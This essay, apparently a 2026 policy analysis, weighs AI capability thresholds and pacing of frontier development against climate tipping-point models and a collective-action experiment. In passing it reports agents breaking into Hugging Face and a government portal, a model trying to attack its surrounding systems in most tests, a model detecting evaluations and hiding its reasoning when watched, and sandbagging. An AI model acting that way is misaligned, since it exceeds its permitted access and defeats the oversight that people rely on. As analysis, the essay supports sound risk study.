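Anthropic announced five days later that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's new filing with the American financial regulator, in which the company based this finding on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the threshold covers both expected and observed progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, read the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed it.

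METR calls this line an early-warning threshold, and an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But if the July models had already crossed it, the announcement came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, models advance as much in that time as they used to in nearly eight months.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in released models alone, because the strongest models were still internal. A government that tested only released models would therefore have noticed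 the acceleration late.

Models themselves can distort test results. OpenAI has a research programme on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists the possibilities that its models recognise tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities change suddenly as models grow. No fixed margin would protect against such a sudden change, because a model could go from below the warning level to above the dangerous one in a single step.

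Companies can also be slow to notice what a model has already done. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the company learned of it only in August. For about two months, the lack of an alarm was no evidence that nothing had happened, much as in Liski and Salanié's model of a catastrophe already under way. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. That target does not cover the time before detection, and until that summer OpenAI had not monitored every run in which its models used tools.

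### Early warning or a movable line

The case for thresholds is that they let a company decide, before it has a finished product to sell, which abilities would worry it. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for spotting progress and planning how to respond, and says it prepared for the High level in biology in June 2025 in the same way. Astra fits this account fairly well, because the definition of Critical was already public when OpenAI needed a specific standard for judging the August results, and OpenAI tightened its rules before release.

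Critics answer that the same company writes the definition, can change it, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its other policies. Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels in March 2025. By August 2026, when its models were close to the threshold, it had updated the threshold again. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

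A company may change a threshold in good faith. If it learns that its old definition measured the wrong thing, it should fix the definition, and Anthropic has committed to reviewing its thresholds whenever it moves to a stricter set of safeguards. But outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one. Publishing each model's result under both the old and the new definition would help them do so.

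The break-in at Hugging Face is perhaps the strongest evidence against relying too much on capability thresholds. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, the highest level, when its agents compromised the company's systems. An agent that acts outside its instructions can do real damage with abilities well below that level. OpenAI later used tasks like those in the July test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below the Critical threshold, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its normal safeguards, while Astra, which is above the threshold, never did in these tests.

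Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it cannot assure investors it will "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### What a crossing obliges a company to do

A capability threshold has little effect if the company may carry on as before after a model crosses it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's earlier policy required it to halt training of a model that crossed a set threshold unless it was sure that the result would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that rule with more flexible responses. One executive said that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

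*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asks whether it had benefited from people who relied on that promise. Both points can be true, because a promise with an escape clause still has value to the people who hear it, and they lose that value when the company uses the clause.

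The social planner in the economic models never faces this problem, because the planner always carries out the best policy when the time comes. A company may find a pause much harder to accept once it has a valuable model and impatient customers, so a promise made beforehand could matter. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, and legal experts told NPR that shareholder pressure may affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

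Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without the old rule. That same month it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. On the day the company's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi replies to a critic of the company by citing, among its costly choices, a delay to an earlier model, Mythos. Anthropic's leaders could have chosen otherwise in each case, though.

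OpenAI has reached a similar position for different reasons. Its framework has only two levels, and Astra is already at the higher one for cybersecurity. A more capable successor has no further cybersecurity threshold to cross, so OpenAI can no longer use the thresholds to decide when to become more careful. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn, it said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now asks its developers for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular model is safe enough for the next stage.

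## Whether unknown AI danger levels justify a comparable jump

Delaying training runs and holding back models are near-term hedges, and climate models seem to offer an argument for much larger hedges against AI risk. AI developers keep making their systems more capable, and people may permanently lose control of them at some unknown level of capability. A climate planner facing an unknown threshold raises the carbon price by about a third in some models and nearly eightfold in another. The possible loss from AI is far larger than a few per cent of output and could come within years, so by this argument, precaution about AI should rise by at least as much.

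The strongest part of this argument is the timing. McInerney and Keller's planner accepts the risk of a collapse mainly because a loss a century away counts for little. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss three years away still counts for 86% of its full size, so a planner who expects the danger within a few years can't accept the risk for the same reason.

The rest of the argument depends on six premises about AI, and it also needs a starting amount of precaution to multiply.

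### A jump from what?

A jump is the ratio of two carbon prices from the same model, but precaution about AI has no agreed price. By late 2026 the usual word for this precaution was "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is sympathetic to the idea but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

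The same policy can produce very different jumps, depending on what we count as precaution. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for safety and other research from 4% to 11%. If we count the share for safety and other research, the jump is 2.75. If we count all the computing power kept away from capability research, the share rises from 36% to 81%, and the jump is 2.25. If we count months of deliberate delay, the jump is undefined because the company starts from zero, as the toy society did.

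The length of a pause doesn't reliably show how much precaution it provides, because its effect depends on what is paused and which milestone is being delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate the effects of several precautions. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The same precaution could therefore honestly be described as six weeks or as three days. A rule that developers must wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three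 and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians with wide ranges.

A proper comparison would solve one model of AI development twice, once with harm that rises smoothly and once with a hidden threshold, and measure precaution in the same unit both times. Without such a calibrated model, nobody can say whether AI calls for a jump of 1.4, 3 or 8. We can still ask whether the conditions that produce a large hedge in the climate models hold for AI.

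### Danger begins at a threshold

Climate planners already account for damage that rises gradually with warming, and a threshold adds the risk of a single step they can't undo. If harm from AI grew gradually with capability, developers would first see smaller accidents and could learn from them.

So far the harm seems to have grown by degrees. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI gains power without better guardrails. This describes a steep but continuous increase. In a passage from the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei also argues that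 AI self-improvement is a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no matter, ranging from AI that makes routine calculations more efficient to a model that builds its own successor without human help.

Harm can rise smoothly while people's ability to undo it disappears abruptly. People can shut down a system that does modest damage, but they may be unable to shut down a slightly more capable one that has copied itself to computers they don't control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggests that a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. Nobody has observed such a point of no return or shown that AI development has only one.

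There is still a case for precaution if there is no threshold. A steep damage curve can justify a high price on its own, and uncertainty about such a curve usually strengthens the case, as it did for damage that rises with the square of warming. DSICE also produces large increases from a yearly hazard, with no fixed threshold in the model. Without a threshold, however, AI policy would lose the argument that one more step could be irreversible.

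### The next steps carry much of the probability

An unknown threshold makes the next step dangerous only if that step may well cross it. In Lemoine and Traeger's run without a threshold, warming rises by about 0.014°C a year on average. That is about 0.4% of the range in which their planner thinks the threshold could lie, so each year adds only a little risk.

AI development may move through the range of possible thresholds much faster than climate change does. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 60 points. Developers then cross a quarter of the range in the first year. If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next 600 points, they cross only 2.5% of the range in that year.

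Not knowing the range is therefore a poor argument for a large hedge. A planner who knows less about where the threshold lies spreads the probability over a wider range, so each step looks safer. That is why a higher upper bound weakened the hedge in Lemoine and Traeger's model. A dislike of unclear probabilities raised their early tax by only a few per cent.

A harmless record so far is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose there is an even chance that a threshold exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 60 points. A developer who advances 15 points a year faces a 12.5% risk in the first year. After two safe years, the chance that there is no threshold has risen from 50% to 67%. But the risk in the third year is higher, at 16.7%, because any threshold must now lie in the remaining 30 points.

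All these figures are invented, and nobody has an AI scale on which to draw such a range with any confidence. But a decision-maker can work backwards from the stakes. If the loss would be 50 times what a year of progress is worth, any yearly risk above 2% is too high. A planner who thinks the range is 60 points should stop, and so should one who thinks it is 600, although only just. One who thinks it is 6,000 points should carry on. People who agree about the loss can therefore disagree about the range by a factor of ten and still agree on what to do.

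### The loss is lasting, and large beside the benefits forgone

A cyberattack that costs hundreds of billions of dollars would be terrible, but the loss is less than 1% of one year's world output, and people could repair most of the damage. Climate planners accept larger losses. A big jump in early precaution for AI would be justified only by a threat closer to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

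People would also lose more from delay than they do in the climate models. Jones, Gans, and Acemoglu and Lensman all find that the best policy depends heavily on what people would give up by waiting. Amodei wants to slow down, but he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The lower the estimated risk that AI kills everyone, the larger the share of that risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. In a scenario unfavorable to delay, successful AI would save everyone who would otherwise die, and 0.8% of people die in each year of waiting. About 1.6% of the people alive at the start would then die during a two-year delay. If the risk from AI is 25%, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk to below 23.8%. If the risk is 2%, the delay has to lower it to about 0.4%.

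A harder objection is that slowing AI might do something irreversible, whereas a climate planner who cuts emissions too deeply can emit more later. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wants much more restraint but concedes that a pause could last too long and let an adversary develop it first. If falling behind is permanent, too much caution may also have a point of no return, and nobody knows where it is either.

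The reply is that a leader can slow down somewhat before losing the lead. How much depends on the size of the lead, which is therefore one of the most important numbers in the debate. A leader might be able to slow down by one year and stay ahead, but not by ten.

### Slowing brings knowledge or protection in time

In the example with a range of 60 points, a 30-point climb over two years carries a 25% risk in the first year and a 50% risk in total. At half the pace, the first year's risk falls to 12.5%, but the climb takes four years and the total risk is still 50%.

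Slowing reduces the risk at a given level only if something useful happens in the extra time. Four cases show how much this matters.

| What happens during the 30-point climb | Risk at full pace (two years) | Risk at half pace (four years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 50% | 50% |
| Research may find the threshold; the chance that it is still hidden halves every two years | 36% | 27% |
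| Safeguards raise the threshold by 5 points a year | 33% | 17% |
| Outside changes lower the threshold by 5 points a year | 67% | 83% |

The second row assumes that the developer stops as soon as researchers locate the threshold. In the third row the threshold rises over time, which has no equivalent in the climate models. Physics fixes an ice sheet's melting point, but the capability at which an AI system becomes dangerous depends partly on the people around it. A model that is good at finding software flaws is less dangerous after defenders have repaired the flaws, and a model that tries to copy itself is less dangerous inside a well-guarded network. At full pace, the developer in the third row gains 15 points a year and the threshold rises by 5, so the gap closes by 10 points a year. At half pace, it closes by 2.5. If safeguards raised the threshold by 7.5 points a year, a developer at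 half pace would never reach it.

The best argument for pacing AI development rather than stopping it depends on whether safeguards can keep moving the danger threshold. If they can, development can continue safely at some speed, and the task is to find that speed. Slower development would only delay reaching a fixed threshold.

Thresholds can also fall over time, as in the last row. Computing power gets cheaper, thieves may steal a model, and users find new uses for existing systems. Slowing down then raises the risk involved in reaching a given level, because conditions have more time to worsen before the developer gets there.

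A hazard-rate model gives another reason why climbing slowly may not be safe. Suppose each year at level 30 carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the hazard rises evenly from zero on the way up. Reaching 30 in two years then carries a risk of about 10%, and reaching it in four years about 19%. After two years, though, the slower developer is only at 15 and has run a risk of about 5%. Slowing down therefore lowers the risk run by any given date but raises the total risk of reaching any given level. Stopping at 30 doesn't help much either, because a society that has survived the climb faces a 41% chance of catastrophe over the next five years, compared with no added risk in the unknown-threshold model.

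AI probably has some of both features. A training run that produces a more capable model is a new step. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running agents on a test, and each further run of the same agents would have carried its own risk. To reduce that kind of danger, developers have to improve the safeguards on existing models whether or not they build new ones.

Amodei thinks extra time is much more useful now than in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. He saw no good use for it then, because models couldn't act as agents or deceive anybody in a serious way. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how training goes wrong, and that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.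 The half-pace climb in the table takes two years longer, the upper end of that range.

The strongest evidence against him is that some ways of learning how dangerous AI models are have been getting worse. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers nonprofit, reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect the test. Westover adds that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

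Engineers would spend at least some of that time on problems they know how to solve. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an article on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These fixes protect against theft, which is one way a threshold can move down. They are little evidence of whether a model will do as its developers intend.

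Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very low. In the example, if the chance that the threshold is still hidden halves only every ten years, halving the pace lowers the risk from 47% to 44%, which is hardly worth losing two years of benefits. Someone who expects safety research to be slow should therefore prefer either a long stop or no stop at all to a moderate slowdown. thezvi makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that careful engineering solves most problems with present systems, but not that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough later.

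### Developers can hold at a level

In an unknown-threshold model, much of the value of caution comes from being able to stop, and inertia reduces that value.

The inertia in AI development is in the companies, since a finished model doesn't grow more capable by itself the way an ocean goes on warming. Lifland's estimate for the six-week postponement shows how little one measure achieves when all the other research carries on. Westover compares the situation to driving towards a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is would be foolish to wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

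Slowing development helps even when it brings no new knowledge. If a decision to stop takes half a year to have any effect, a developer at full pace gains another 7.5 points in the meantime, so it needs a warning at least 7.5 points before the threshold. At half pace, a warning 3.75 points before the threshold is enough.

Westover criticizes a policy under which a company halts only if outside auditors find its safety argument for a particular model unconvincing. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models, since they have no mature science to rely on and would be under heavy pressure to let development continue. Such a policy would also penalize openness, because a company that never releases a model or tests it on risky tasks gives the auditors less to object to. He would start with blunter rules, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

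Amodei takes the opposite view of the details. According to Diario TI, instead of limits on computing power, he would prefer a government agency that blocks the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. OpenAI also wants developers to prove that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. It suggests that capability be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and that the first test be whether people can still monitor the model. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI gives values for the thresholds, and a developer can't stop at a threshold that nobody has specified. Both companies leave the hardest part, setting those values, to somebody else or to a later date.

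Outsiders have trouble confirming that a pause took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the postponement made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the news. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

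Better records would answer much of this objection. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they use their computing power, and they want an independent auditor to check the figures. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee and could confirm when a training run starts. A pause would still be expensive, but other companies would be able to see that it was real.

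### One planner decides

The planner in the climate models bears the whole loss and controls everyone's emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when ten people share one threshold and each decides alone, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

In the experiment, 500 students at a German university played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, with every value equally likely, and a computer drew the threshold after they had paid.

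| Threshold (chips) | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | None for certain; one had a 7% chance |

The sudden break between the second and third rows is what the theory predicts. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 comes back. If the threshold lies in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the player who buys it. In a range 20 chips wide, it lowers the chance by a twentieth, worth only €0.75. The player is better off keeping the money, although the same chip is worth €8 to the group as a whole. The dividing line is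 at a width of

15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips.

In the widest range, the group would have done best to buy all 200 chips. Each player would then have ended with €10, whereas each would have lost €4 if nobody had bought any. As the uncertainty grew, the best number of chips for the group to buy rose from 150 to 200, but the number it bought fell from 151 to 77, even though players' average pledges rose slightly.

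As the climate argument holds, an unknown danger level can justify a large hedge for a single planner. Among rival AI developers, though, the same uncertainty can remove each one's own reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg think countries in this position need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, even the widest range would fall inside the line, and each player would gain by contributing as long as the others did. A developer may therefore have enough reason to hold back under great uncertainty if it believes a catastrophe would kill its own staff along with everybody else, but not if it thinks the danger is exaggerated or that other people would bear most of the harm. Even inside the line, the players have to trust one another,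 because contributing nothing is still the best response when nobody else contributes, and two groups failed even though they knew the threshold exactly.

The game differs from AI in other ways. Every chip counted towards the total, but the most reckless developer might cross an AI threshold even if the other nine hold back. The students played only once for real money, whereas companies watch each other for years and can ask governments for rules. The students also knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports an experiment with ambiguous thresholds, where players don't know the probabilities, which is closer to the position of AI developers. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, studies thresholds that move, which would also suit AI better than a fixed range.

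In *Tipping Points and Business-as-Usual in a Global Carbon Commons*, Harrison and Lagunoff (2015) model countries that compete over many years for a shared stock of carbon in forests, soils and fuels. Each country wants to use some of it now. Their formula for the case without a tipping point implies that if one planner would use 10% of the stock in each period, two identical countries acting separately would use 18% between them, and five would use 36%. When the stock falls past a tipping point, the countries use it faster because saving what remains no longer does them much good, although for a time an agreement could still prevent the collapse. An AI developer who believes that a rival has already made disaster unavoidable has the same reason to speed up.

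80,000 Hours points out that since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar requirements. OpenAI complains that it keeps making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and says its September pause hurt its competitive position.

Rivalry between countries may be less of an obstacle to slowing AI development than people often assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and may benefit from theft. If American developers slow down, Chinese ones have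 less to copy and slow down too. That makes a slowdown of several months possible without an agreement, though Lifland acknowledges that it doesn't allow for the many years he wants.

### What people asked for in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Lifland and colleagues quote it, the letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It leaves open whether and when to use those tools to slow down. This request is the easiest to defend because it needs only a fair chance that some of the six premises are true, and it directly addresses the lack of a single planner.

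Amodei's September request is more specific. He wants evaluators embedded in every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The case for his plan would be just as strong if danger rose steeply without a sharp threshold. But because he asks for only a year or two, the plan depends on dangerous levels being close and safety research being quick. It also depends on the lead over China lasting. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he combines the plan with restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development.

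Lifland and Westover ask for far more. Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. His argument requires that the loss be lasting and that developers be able to stop for years, but not that safety research progress quickly, which he doesn't expect. If negotiation fails, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

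The main political opposition to slowing AI development is about international competition rather than how dangerous AI is. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. These opponents can accept that AI has a dangerous threshold and still refuse to slow down because they think the other side won't. Others object to delay because they want AI's benefits sooner, as in Bostrom's models.

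American voters seem to favor caution. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which the podcast's author considers very hard to reach at present levels of concern.

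| Premise | What happens to the case if it is false | How it stands for AI | Who depends on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger begins at a threshold | A high price may still be right, but not because of a hidden point of no return | Harm so far has grown by degrees; a limit on recovery is possible but unobserved | People who want a complete stop |
| The next steps carry much of the probability | Early restraint removes little risk | No agreed scale or range | Anyone who wants to slow down now |
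| The loss is lasting, and large beside the benefits forgone | Delay costs more than it saves | Plausible for extinction or loss of control, weak for most cyberattacks | Lifland and Westover; people who want AI's benefits soon deny it |
| Slowing brings knowledge or protection in time | Slowing only postpones the same risk, or adds to it | Good for security, disputed for alignment; safeguards may move the threshold | Amodei |
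| Developers can hold at a level | Caution has to begin much earlier | Short pauses have happened; outsiders can barely check them | Lifland, and OpenAI's plan for successive thresholds |
| One planner decides | Rivals hold back less than would be best for all of them | False without an agreement or enforcement | Everyone who wants a long slowdown; Trump's objection rests on its being false |
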